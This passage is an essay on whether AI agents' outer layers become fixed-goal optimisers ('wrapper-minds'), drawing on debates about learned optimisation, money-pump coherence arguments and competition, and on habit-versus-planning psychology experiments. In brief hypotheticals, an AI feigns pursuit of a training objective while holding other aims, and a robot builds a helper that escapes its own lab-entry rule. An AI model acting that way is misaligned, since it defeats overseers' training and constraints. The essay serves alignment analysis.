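On average, searching with even a faulty simulator was slightly better than not searching, although it lost most of the improvement in safety. Some tasks went much worse with more candidates. When the simulator misjudged positions, the robot handed over a soda successfully in 50% of attempts with five candidates and 10% with 75. When it underestimated how strongly the arm would respond, the robot broke a safety rule in 40% of attempts to place a banana with five candidates and 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks because they showed the effect clearly, and each figure comes from only ten attempts, so the results are better evidence that the effect can happen than of how often it does.

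Choosing at random but favouring high scores, instead of always taking the highest, raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% when the simulator exaggerated the arm's response. It helped much less when the simulator misjudged positions. Adjusting the relative weight of safety and progress worked well for some tasks but made results worse under one of the three kinds of error.

A stricter rule rejected every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. With misjudged positions, it still selected an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had five candidates, and in 161 when it had 75. The simulator had predicted that all of these movements were safe, so no filter that relied on the same predictions could have caught them. An outer layer that checks the search's answers therefore needs its own source of information, such as a sensor that stops the arm when it touches something.

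## Whether outer layers tend to become fixed-goal optimisers

Searching every possible plan takes a great deal of computation and tends to find the plans its evaluator most overrates. An agent might still have an optimiser at the top level because training produced one, competition favoured one, or somebody built one deliberately. Much of the AI safety literature assumes that a sufficiently capable AI will have one.

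In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked why writers on AI kept assuming that an advanced AI would have a single, unchanging final goal, and that its "outermost loop" would be an optimiser that uses all its other abilities to pursue that goal. Nostalgebraist called such an agent a wrapper-mind, because the optimiser wraps around everything else.

A wrapper-mind's abilities come from what is inside the wrapper. If it plays chess well, that is because it contains a good chess player, since wanting paperclips gives it no knowledge of how to win at chess. The same is true of planning, proving theorems and working out what other people think. Humans have general abilities like these and use them for one purpose after another. A child who loves spaceships at eight may study astronautical engineering at eighteen and the physics of disordered magnets at thirty, without any fixed goal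 that covers all three. Nostalgebraist saw no reason why an AI couldn't work the same way.

The answer matters for safety because people could hope to reason with an AI whose goals respond to what it learns. A wrapper-mind might fully understand a criticism of its goal and still have no reason to change the goal.

### Three properties in one name

The term "wrapper-mind" combines an outer layer that optimises, a goal that never changes, and a strict hierarchy in which nothing lower down can alter the goal. An agent can have some of these properties without the others:

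| Agent | Outer layer optimises | Goal is fixed | Lower parts can't change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thermostat that nobody adjusts | No | Yes | Yes |
| A robot that optimises its whole day for a goal that a built-in calendar changes every Monday | Yes | No | Yes |
| A robot that optimises its whole day but revises its utility function as it learns what people in the office like | Yes | No | No |
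| A person, on nostalgebraist's account | No | No | No |

An argument for one property may therefore not support the others. For example, the robot that learns what people like is a global optimiser at every moment, but Sam can change its goal by telling it that he has given up coffee.

It is also hard to say what makes a goal fixed. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, a parent who claims to love their child unconditionally hears about a machine that could replace the child's mind with Napoleon's, and realises that their love had conditions. The parent's values may have changed, or the parent may have described them better. A defender of wrapper-minds could argue that the parent always had one complicated goal that covered such cases. Behaviour alone can't refute this, because any behaviour fits some utility function over whole histories. Calling a goal fixed is therefore informative only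 as a claim about the agent's internals, namely that some part stores the goal and no other part can rewrite it.

### Does varied training put a planner on top?

Thane Ruthenis's essay *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that training pushes an agent's outer layer towards becoming a fixed-goal optimiser. A training process adjusts an agent whenever the agent scores badly on some measure, R. Ruthenis agrees that agents often don't need to pursue R explicitly. A calculator only has to get its sums right, and fast habits are often as good as planning. But if the training environments are extremely varied and the agent keeps meeting new situations, each habit that survives because it usually leads to a high score will fail in some environment. Ruthenis concludes that only an agent that represents R and aims at it can do well everywhere.

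He also argues that such an agent will pursue nothing else. In some environments it will have barely enough resources to score well, so spending any on another aim will make it fail, and training will weaken that aim. He expects real training to move agents towards being wrapper-minds without producing a clean one. It might stop halfway, as he thinks it did with humans.

Charles Foster replied that Ruthenis had combined two questions: how an agent makes decisions, and what it wants. Suppose an agent wants something other than R but understands that it is in training. It can score well as a means to its own ends, and the training process can't distinguish it from an agent that wants R. Foster also found the argument circular. If every agent that fails to pursue R is said to have had too little variety in its training, it is true by definition that enough variety produces agents that pursue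 R.

Ruthenis then restated the argument in terms of memory. An agent can't store a heuristic, or rule of thumb, for every situation it will meet, so it needs a generator that produces new ones on the spot. This generator has to be "higher in hierarchy" than the heuristics, because it must be able to suppress or edit them when the environment changes and they stop working.

Foster agreed that a capable agent needs a generator, but asked why the heuristics couldn't call it "as a temporary subroutine". One heuristic might be to think about how to get back to a familiar situation whenever the agent is in a strange one. It would call the generator, store any new heuristics the generator produced, and let the agent carry on as before.

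Suppose the delivery robot's lift breaks down. Under Foster's arrangement, the robot has a rule to call the generator whenever a route fails twice. The generator suggests the goods lift, and the robot stores this as a new rule and moves on to the next errand. Under Ruthenis's arrangement, the generator is always in charge and deletes any rule that no longer serves R. Both robots deliver the parcel. The need to remove old rules doesn't favour either design, since a simple rule such as "drop any rule that has failed three times in a row" could remove them. Ruthenis ended up "ambivalent on the structure" of the generator, which he thought might be a fixed wrapper or might emerge from the heuristics working together. He thereby gives up most of the case for an optimising outer layer, but not his claim that training will aim the generator at something close to R.

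Foster doubted that claim too, because training can only reinforce what an agent does. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a boat that happens to score points by circling in a lagoon gets rewarded for circling. It then seldom reaches the finish line, and training weakens the behaviour that would take it there. A chess program that has learned to protect its king will never get a new reward for exposing it. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproduction but gave them a planning ability they can use for almost any goal.

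Ruthenis answered that the circling would never become more skilful unless the extra skill raised the score, and that an agent needs a lot of training before it can deliberately steer its own training. This is a good reason to expect training to influence what an agent's early abilities are for, but it doesn't guarantee what the finished agent's goals will be.

The training argument convincingly supports the claim that an agent in a varied world needs a general way of solving new problems. It doesn't establish whether that problem-solver controls the agent or is directed by an outer layer.

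### Short programs and fast programs

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives another reason to expect training to produce search. Training tends to favour simple policies, and a search can be a compact way to encode a complicated policy. Suppose a robot has to find its way around a building with 1,000 rooms. A table of which door to take next, for every starting point and destination, has 999,000 entries. A route-finder needs only a map and a short program, and works out each entry when the robot needs it. If the robot can also map a new building when it arrives, the trained policy doesn't have to store the map either.

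A learned search may pursue an objective its designers didn't intend. Hubinger and colleagues point out that far more objectives perform well in training than match what the designers wanted, so some unintended objectives will probably be simpler than any intended one.

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, replied that short programs are often slow. Bogosort, for example, shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Human programmers like short programs because they save the programmer's time. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, instead looks for the settings that give the best results when the network has a fixed amount of computation and memory for each pass. Any computation or memory used to compare candidates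 is unavailable for producing a better answer directly.

Vendrov imagined a network with 50 steps in sequence, each with up to 100 million multiplications and additions. If scoring a batch of routes takes ten steps, and each batch depends on the results of the last, the network can score only five batches. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that penalising computing time might make learned optimisers less likely, but they called the penalty a "double-edged sword" because it might also favour an optimiser whose objective is quicker to compute than the intended one.

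Vendrov allowed for exceptions. Randomly generated mazes offer few shortcuts to learn, so a network might have to search. Evolution also had to fit its instructions into a small genome, which favours short programs in a way that gradient descent doesn't. His argument covers only search, in the sense of comparing many candidates, so training could still produce an agent that steers towards a goal, as a thermostat does.

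Wentworth thought this sense of "search" was too narrow. He also counted the way people work through subproblems and analogies as search, because it can solve a wide range of problems. Vendrov called it "not very search-like". So they disagreed partly about what to call what networks would learn.

The limit on steps has also mattered less since 2022, because many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and can spread a search over many passes. The computation a search needs is still a reason to search sparingly, but it is now a weaker reason to think that training won't produce search at all.

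Compression, like the need for a generator, bears on whether an agent contains an optimiser, but not on whether that optimiser is the outer layer. When a route-finder replaces the table of routes, the outer layer is still a list of rooms, which is too short to be worth compressing. An agent with thousands of rules for different situations would be a better candidate, since a single objective might replace them all. But the agent would then have to plan its whole life from that objective, which is where search requires the most computation.

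### The professor and the dean

The best-known argument that outer layers tend to become optimisers comes from decision theory. If an agent has inconsistent preferences, others can exploit it. Capable agents won't let this happen, so their preferences will be consistent. An agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximises expected utility.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates exploitation with a story set in 1955. A dean has three contracts on his desk:

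- Contract A is for a full professor at $5,000.
- Contract B is for an associate professor at $5,500.
- Contract C is for an assistant professor at $6,000.

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case she gets more prestige for slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C. She then pays $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same trades again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

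If she knows what is coming, she can escape. Suppose there will be only three offers. She can see that once she has B, she will pay to get A back, so accepting B means ending up with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she takes C and stops.

Gustafsson therefore gives a version that works against people who look ahead. Applied to the same contracts, it has the dean announce three offers in advance:

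1. She can pay $20 now to keep A, and there will be no more offers.
2. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B. If she accepts, there will be no more offers.
3. If she refuses again, he will offer to swap A for C.

She reasons backwards from the third offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and paying $20 to keep A, and she pays. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

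This is a strong case against preferences that go round in a circle, but an agent needs more than that to count as maximising expected utility. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
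- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when everything else is equal.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, the agent will give up B for A at a small enough risk of C, and will keep B if that risk is large enough.

Gustafsson defends the first three with money pumps, but has only a similar argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and the same to avoid a 0.1% risk, or a risk a million times smaller. This may be foolish, but the agent avoids a risk in return for its penny, so it isn't a guaranteed loss.

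### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that AI safety researchers often cite a nonexistent theorem, which supposedly shows that an agent will end up worse off than it could have been unless it acts like an expected-utility maximiser. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are, but they depend on further assumptions, and Thornley thinks the ones needed to argue for completeness are doubtful.

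Suppose an agent can have a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If it were indifferent, offering an extra dollar with the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference with the dollar added, it has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

This seems to leave the agent open to exploitation. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar. Someone offers to swap both for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. The agent's preferences don't rule out either swap, so it might accept both and end up a dollar poorer.

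Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up the egg with the dollar, it refuses the egg without the dollar and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between the album and the egg. Thornley shows that the policy works in general for agents that know what offers are coming, can reason backwards, and have transitive strict preferences.

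Gustafsson rejects policies like this because he thinks a rational choice depends only on the options that are still available. Once the egg with the dollar is gone, the fact that the agent could have had it is a sunk cost. Thornley replies that he is predicting what advanced AIs will do, not saying what rationality requires. A designer can give an AI a memory of what it has turned down and a rule about using it. By committing to that rule, the agent avoids exploitation without ranking everything on one scale.

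In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue instead that agents with incomplete preferences do end up worse off than they need to be. Wentworth had once thought otherwise. His example was an agent that never swaps a mushroom pizza for an anchovy pizza, or an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one. But suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza and could swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for mushroom with extra cheese. It refuses the first swap and never gets the extra cheese. Thornley agreed that this agent does badly, but blamed the fact that it considers one swap at a time. An agent that considered both swaps together would accept them.

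*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns this reply into a set of proofs. Petersen's agent compares whole plans and discards any that is worse than another available plan. It can choose any of the rest except plans that were worse than one it could have chosen earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, including in a wide range of cases where it doesn't know how events will turn out.

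One worry is that gaps in an agent's preferences would disappear in practice, because each choice would limit later ones until the agent behaved as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't decide between hay and water, each five metres away. The mule could go either way at first, but once it sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable. Petersen proves that certain gaps always remain in some cases where new options come as a surprise. A commenter in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling", meaning that the agent's preferences get filled in at the start instead of gradually. This fairly describes the mule's walk, which looks just like that of a mule that prefers hay, but the apparent preference comes from the plan the mule happened to pick, and it may set off for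 the water the next day.

### What consistency costs and what it predicts

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, is more sympathetic to the money-pump argument for completeness, at least as a guide to how AIs will behave. But he doubts that capable agents will become fully immune to exploitation, because immunity would benefit them less than the story of the dean suggests.

Many company boards decide by majority vote, although this can produce preferences like the professor's. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer an office in Leeds to one in Bristol, Bob and Carol prefer Bristol to Cardiff, and Carol and Alice prefer Cardiff to Leeds. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the board's are circular. Boards survive, probably because few people are in a position to exploit this. To exploit the professor, the dean had to know his preferences and control all three contracts. Real fraudsters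 usually lie, which works just as well on people with consistent preferences.

Becoming more consistent also takes effort that an agent could put into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better. And making perfectly consistent choices over a detailed model of the world takes an impractical amount of computation. Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation may push agents towards rough consistency, mainly in situations they meet often or where somebody is likely to take advantage of them.

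Even if we knew that an agent was perfectly consistent, we could predict little about what it would do. Suppose someone pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. This looks like a money pump, but Bales notes that it also maximises the utility function of someone who wants a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. To predict anything, we need to know what kinds of things the agent cares about, and the consistency argument doesn't establish this.

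The argument therefore applies only to behaviour, not structure, since the robot with the lookup table would be just as hard to exploit as one that searches.

Gustafsson's examples also give little support to the idea of a fixed goal, because they hold the agent's preferences constant and so can't show that preferences must stay constant. An agent can lose money by changing its mind. A company might pay to move from Leeds to Bristol and then, under new managers, pay to move back. If the company could have foreseen this, it should have stayed in Leeds. But if the new managers had learned something about Bristol, both moves may have been sensible at the time. So agents have a reason to avoid goal changes they can predict, but not those that come from learning.

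### Do agents that maximise win?

In the comments on Turner's essay about searching over all plans, Wei Dai imagined two AIs that start with equal abilities and resources. One tries to choose the highest-scoring plan, or come as close as it can, and the other doesn't. Dai argued that the second would lose, for example in economic competition. Designers who preferred a different kind of outer layer might then have to abandon it to keep up.

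Turner thought this was backwards, because an agent that maximises over all plans wastes computation on considering foolish plans and on guarding its evaluator against them. An agent has more resources left to achieve its goals if it ignores most possible plans and chooses carefully what to think about next.

The Tileworld experiments support Turner up to a point, since the agent that replanned after every step did worse than the one that kept to its plan when planning was slow. But Dai only required the agent to "do its best to approximate" maximising. On a real machine, the program that gets the best results may search rarely and follow rules most of the time, like the letter-sorting program. If such a program counts as the best approximation, Dai is right, but his argument doesn't favour an optimising outer layer. If it doesn't count, an agent that maximises may well get worse results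 than that program.

Competition acts on behaviour. A customer who wants a parcel by noon doesn't care whether a delivery robot compared a million plans or followed a rule. Competition will tend to eliminate rules that lose money and spread those that save time or prevent disasters.

Competition may do more to favour agents with a single goal, because the effect of diverting even a small share of resources compounds over time. Suppose two firms each earn 5% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its earnings on another goal and so grows by 4.5%. After 50 years the first firm is 27% larger, and after 500 years it is 11 times as large.

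But an agent with several goals can also reinvest everything for now and use the gains later. The competition may not last for centuries, because one AI could get far enough ahead to stop its rivals. That AI would need to be good at pursuing goals, but it wouldn't need to be a pure optimiser. People also have some control over which agents get to compete. A trading program that won't break the law gives up some profit, but most banks would rather run it than one that might land them in court.

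### Building one on purpose

Vladimir Nesov, who has taken part in many of these debates, agrees that human values aren't like a wrapper-mind's goal. His concern is that agents with changeable values might still build wrapper-minds. Even if no agent turned into one by itself, somebody could make one deliberately, because "you can always wrap a mind in a plan evaluation loop". Such a loop might look like this:

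```
FIXED-GOAL WRAPPER
goal = a description that nothing can change
repeat:
    plans  = the mind's suggestions for achieving goal
    scores = the mind's estimate of how well each plan
             achieves goal
    do the first step of the plan with the highest score
```

Nesov calls this a rather inefficient algorithm and a very bad idea for most goals, but he expects that determined people could make it more efficient.

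DragonGod, another participant, objected that nobody knows how to build a capable wrapper-mind. People can program utility maximisers for simple virtual worlds, but sophisticated AIs come from search-like processes such as training, and DragonGod thinks these don't produce utility maximisers. Future AIs would have the same problem if they wanted to build one. Nesov replied that people might acquire the skill within five years, and AIs much sooner. To rule out wrapper-minds, DragonGod would have to show that they are impossible even for someone trying to build one.

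Nesov is right that the design is possible, and a programmer could write a crude version around an existing language model in an afternoon. But the result may not be a powerful optimiser, because the loop can only choose among plans the mind suggests and relies on the mind to score them. If the mind leaves out plans that conflict with its own values, or gives them low scores, those values will still shape most of what happens, and the loop will be a weak outer layer. If the mind cooperates fully, the agent becomes better at pursuing its goal but also more exposed to the errors that wide search finds.

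The other part of the construction argument is that wrapper-minds are worth building. Nesov thinks that people, or AIs with human-like values, would eventually do well to build them to manage the universe. The usual reason given is that fixed-goal optimisers are the best at achieving goals, including humanity's, so never building one would waste an enormous opportunity. Turner doubted that they are the best at this.

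Nostalgebraist thinks wrapper-minds are among the worst things anyone could build. A powerful optimiser pushes everything to extremes, including whatever its goal leaves out, so even someone who shares most of its values would probably hate the result. Since the goal can't change, its builders have to get it right the first time. It is as if an eight-year-old who loved spaceships could decide what they would do as an adult for the next 30 million years. An agent that expects to learn more about what it values therefore has a strong reason not to build a wrapper-mind. But this won't stop a builder who is careless, or who feels sure they have nothing left to learn.

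Agents might also move towards this design by accident when they build successors. Suppose the delivery robot has the goal that parcels arrive on time and a rule that it must not enter the laboratory. If it builds a second robot to help, it has good reason to pass on the goal, because a helper that shares it will deliver more parcels. But the rule covers only its own movements, so it could build a helper that drives through the laboratory. After several generations, only the goal might be left. This isn't inevitable, since someone who cares about being a good friend won't build a robot to murder a friend. If the rule were to keep all robots out of the laboratory, the delivery robot would have a reason to pass it on. Designers who want an outer layer's rules to last should therefore make them apply to whatever the agent builds.

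## Which layer is on top in people and animals

Psychologists can't read a brain the way a programmer reads code, so they use experiments to find out what kind of outer layer a person or a rat has. They set up situations in which planning and habit would lead to different choices, and see which choice the person or animal makes.

In this research, a habit is a tendency to repeat what has worked before in the same situation. On the usual account, the brain keeps a running estimate, called a cached value, of how well each action has worked, and looks it up when the situation returns. Habits therefore don't need a world model, whereas planning uses one to work out what each action would lead to now.

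### Spoiling the reward

The classic test is reward devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets less desirable, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with something that makes it ill. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing no longer delivers pellets, so the rat can't learn from new experience that pressing now has bad results. If it presses less, it must be using what it already knows about what the lever delivers. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* would call this behaviour goal-directed because the rat knows what the action leads to and acts on how much it currently wants that result.

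According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, animals with little training work less for food they no longer want, while animals with a lot of training keep working for it.

Habit can therefore drive behaviour that planning would reject, but this doesn't prove that planning couldn't have stopped it. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes a common explanation, in which the two compete and habit gets stronger with practice until it outweighs planning. If so, neither has final authority over the other, and the rat has no outer layer in the strict sense.

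### A win by the unusual route

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues developed a test for people called the two-step task. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. In each round, the player chooses between two symbols, and the choice leads to one of two coloured screens. Each symbol leads to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other screen 30%. Each screen offers two more symbols, and choosing one may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

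Suppose the left symbol leads to the blue screen 70% of the time and to the green screen otherwise, and the right symbol does the reverse. A player chooses left, lands on green, and wins. A player acting on habit would tend to choose left again, because left has just led to a win. A player who plans would lean towards right, because right is more likely to lead back to green. If the win raises the planner's estimate of the green screen's value by 10p, the value of choosing right goes up by 7p and the value of choosing left by only 3p.

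The players used both habit and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their opening choice, as expected from habit, but the effect also depended on whether they had arrived by the usual route, as expected from planning. In the best-fitting model, the typical player gave cached values a weight of 61% and planning 39%. Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains and found that a signal in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with habit learning, reflected the planner's predictions too, so the two systems may be less separate than the theory implies.

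The task seems to measure planning better than habit. According to *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, planning scores predict whether people can control their habits in a devaluation test, but studies have not found that the other score, which measures how often players repeat choices that were just rewarded, tracks habit formation. Something other than habit might cause this repetition.

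### Planning that sets off habits

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, proposed that a habit is a chain of actions that runs from start to finish once triggered. In their example, someone decides to eat at a restaurant across the road, which triggers a habit of walking to the crossing, looking and crossing. The person then returns to planning to choose from the menu. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* traces this idea to the psychologist William James, who thought that people deliberate only now and then, mainly to select and launch habitual actions.

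Dezfouli and Balleine had 15 people play 270 rounds of a two-step game with slot machines, in which the same two keys worked at both stages. If a player wins after pressing left, then right, and next time runs "left, right" as a single unit, they will press right at the second stage whichever machine appears. The rival theory put habit and planning at the same level, with an arbitrator choosing between them at every step. It predicted no such carry-over, because a win on one machine is no reason to press the same key on the other.

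When the machine differed from the one in the round before, players who had just won and repeated their first key also tended to repeat their second. They did so only when they pressed the second key within about 0.44 seconds, which suggests that they weren't stopping to choose. A statistical comparison also strongly favoured models with action sequences.

This is good evidence that people run sequences automatically, but weaker evidence about what selects those sequences. Dezfouli and Balleine assumed that planning selects them, partly because of earlier work on rodents, but they acknowledged that simple learning from reward could have selected the sequences in their experiment.

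### Habits that choose goals

Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, put habit above planning. A planner needs a goal, and there are too many possible goals to evaluate them all. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, illustrate how habit can supply the goal with the example of a journalist who covers a different story every day. Getting interviews was a good goal yesterday and will be again today, so the journalist can select it by habit. But interviewing the president takes different steps from interviewing a dissident, so the journalist has to plan those steps.

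Cushman and Morris tested this in several experiments with modified versions of the two-step task. One version has four opening actions, and each round offers two of them. Actions 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue screen, and actions 2 and 4 to a red one. Each of the four has the same low probability of leading to a green screen instead.

Suppose a player chooses action 1, aiming for blue, but lands on green and wins. A later round offers action 3, which is also a way to aim for blue. A pure planner would ignore the win, because every action is equally likely to lead to green. Neither a habit of choosing action 1 nor a habitual sequence that starts with it would make the player more likely to choose action 3. But if the win has strengthened the goal of reaching blue, the player should be more likely to choose it. Kool and colleagues report that people showed this effect in several experiments.

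So reward can strengthen a goal as well as an action, but this doesn't show whether a strengthened goal can resist planning. In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) had 86 people judge moving shapes by colour, shape or direction, with a cue on each trial showing which rule applied. Correct answers under one rule earned a reward 85% of the time, compared with 15% under the other two. After the rewards stopped, people were still more accurate and slightly faster with the favoured rule, but they had no measurable trouble switching to the others. But the experimenters chose the rule on every trial, so people never had to choose a goal for themselves.

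### A hierarchy with three levels

In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) tested the two kinds of habit against each other. They pointed out that in the original game, a win looks the same whichever screen the player has come through. A player acting out of habit might therefore learn only that the sequence "left, right" wins, and this would look the same as a habit of pressing left. So they replaced wins and losses with scores from −5 to 5 and gave each route its own final screen. The 96 players in the analysis still tended to repeat an opening choice that had led to a good score, and they also used action sequences.

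In a second experiment, with 197 players in the analysis, both opening choices had the same 20% chance of leading to a red screen, where the reward was the same for either key. A good score on that screen therefore gave a planner no reason to prefer either opening. It still made people more likely to repeat the opening, but not the whole sequence. Morris and Cushman concluded that planning selects the sequences, as Dezfouli and Balleine had assumed, while cached values also influence single actions.

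A player who believed in lucky streaks might repeat the same opening as part of a plan, expecting it to lead to red again. Morris and Cushman told players that the chances never changed and excluded 84 who didn't believe this or didn't believe that the two red keys paid the same, but some of the others may still have had doubts.

Both accounts can be right if the hierarchy has three levels. Habit supplies a goal, planning finds a way to reach it, and habitual sequences carry out the steps. The journalist seeks interviews out of habit, plans a trip to get one, and buys the train ticket without thinking about it. Dezfouli and Balleine studied how planning relates to the habits below it, and Cushman and Morris studied how it relates to the habits above it. None of these experiments measured all three levels together, so this reconciliation is plausible but still needs a direct test.

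Adding another level still leaves open which level is outermost. The journalist might ask herself whether to stay in journalism, which would put planning above her habit of seeking interviews. But if she asks this only when something has gone wrong at work, a habit would determine when she plans. The experiments mostly measure how strongly each process influences a choice, but identifying the outer layer requires knowing which process can overrule the other.

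In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) trained 60 people in habitual sequences, then gave them 600 milliseconds to respond with actions that either matched the habit or conflicted with it. At least half of the participants adjusted the habit's influence to the context, which suggests that something regulates habits even when people hardly have time to think.

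The other set concerns how much people plan. In the original two-step task, planning more doesn't earn more money. Kool and colleagues describe a redesigned version in which players who planned more won more. When the experimenters multiplied the stakes by five, people planned more in the redesigned task but not in the original, so they weren't just trying harder whenever more money was at stake.

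Kool and colleagues suggest that people learn from past results when planning is worthwhile, because calculating its value each time would use up the effort the calculation was meant to save. If they are right, a learned policy decides when to search, as in an agent with a non-optimising outer layer. The stakes experiments fit this proposal, but they show only that people adjust how much they plan, not how they make that adjustment.

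### How far ahead people look

Human search is narrow even in small games. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied one such game in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*. As *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes it, the game has six positions with two moves from each, and every move wins or loses a known amount. Players plan two to eight moves, so they have 4 to 256 sequences to choose from.

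Huys and colleagues found that people prune a sequence, or stop considering it, when they come to a large loss. This saves a lot of work, because ruling out one of the two opening moves in an eight-move round removes 128 sequences at once. But if one sequence loses 100 points and then wins 160, while the best alternative wins 20, someone who stops at the loss will miss the better sequence. People kept pruning even when it lost them many points. The pruning appears to be a reflex, so in this game a part that does no planning could cut the planner's search short.

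People also stop short of the end and use habit to fill in the rest. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this "plan-until-habit". The planner looks *k* steps ahead, adds up the rewards it foresees, and then adds the cached value of whatever it would do next:

value = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + ... + γ^(*k*−1) *r*_(*k*−1) + γ^*k* × cached value

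Here each *r* is the reward at one step and γ is the discount factor. If *k* is zero, the person acts purely on habit. As *k* increases, more of the value comes from planning.

Their game had three stages, and the reward was in one of four final places. Each choice usually led one way and sometimes the other. After a player found the reward, the three strategies recommended different opening choices for the next round:

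| Route to the reward | Full planning | One step of planning, then habit | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, then usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, then unusual | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual, then usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Unusual, then unusual | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice, and another 15 had 0.7 seconds. Both groups mixed full planning with the one-step strategy in their opening choices, and the hurried group relied more on the latter. The best-fitting models of those choices did not include habit alone as a strategy.

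This result counts against the idea that habit selects goals. Keramati and colleagues say that a model in which reward strengthens goals predicts much the same pattern as habit alone, but they found a different pattern. However, the reward in their game usually stayed in one place for several rounds, so players may have had an obvious goal and little need to select one by habit. Habitual goal selection probably matters more in some situations than in others.

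Experience lets people look further ahead. Much of the evidence comes from a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes a model of how people play it. The model scores a position by adding up its features, explores the most promising moves first, drops poor ones, and sometimes leaves out a feature to mimic human oversights. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a similar model to players' moves and found that players planned more deeply as they gained expertise.

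Even experienced players consider only a tiny fraction of the ways a game could go. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) uses a model fitted to people who had played for hours. The model expands 636 positions per search and looks about five moves ahead, although there are 45 million ways to play just the first five moves. When people think about a game they have never played, their simulations are faster and shallower still.

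People can also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), people traced a path on their phones to collect gems without crossing the same point twice. Going to the nearest gem solved some of the puzzles, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. People tended to plan only about as far ahead as each puzzle required.

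These limits make it very unlikely that people search through detailed plans covering their whole lives. They don't rule out a search over a coarse model, in which five steps might be a degree, a job, a move abroad, a family and retirement.

### From games to whole lives

Laboratory tasks provide little evidence about goals on that scale. The "goals" that Cushman and Morris studied, for example, were coloured screens a few seconds away. *What's the Goal?* (2026) points out that the experimenter usually fixes the possible situations, actions, rewards and horizon. In everyday life, people often have to settle these for themselves. Even in the laboratory, one participant may be trying to win money while another is trying to avoid embarrassment.

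Habits also need repetition. A player can learn over hundreds of rounds that the blue screen is worth reaching, but people choose careers too rarely for habit in the laboratory sense to explain much of the choice. Upbringing, imitation or the kind of identity that Ngo describes may matter more. Goals may also come before rewards. According to *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2026), people can find a new outcome rewarding just because it serves their current goal, so goals help to determine what counts as a reward.

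Some research gets closer to lasting goals. *Building momentum* (2025) uses a card game in which players pursue one of three goals over many rounds and can switch at any time. Its model gives the current goal a bonus, so the chance of keeping it is

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + β*A*))),

where *b* is the bonus, *A* is how much better the current goal is than the best alternative, and β is how sensitive the player is to the difference. If *b* is 2 and the goals are equally good, the player keeps the current one 88% of the time. A better goal may come along without causing a switch, much as a bold agent in Tileworld sticks to its plan.

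*Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) found that planning in the two-step task helped predict how far people with alcohol problems acted on their intentions about drinking. The task therefore measures something that matters outside the laboratory. But these intentions are much narrower than a person's view of how to live, and nobody has tested which part of a person can overrule that view.

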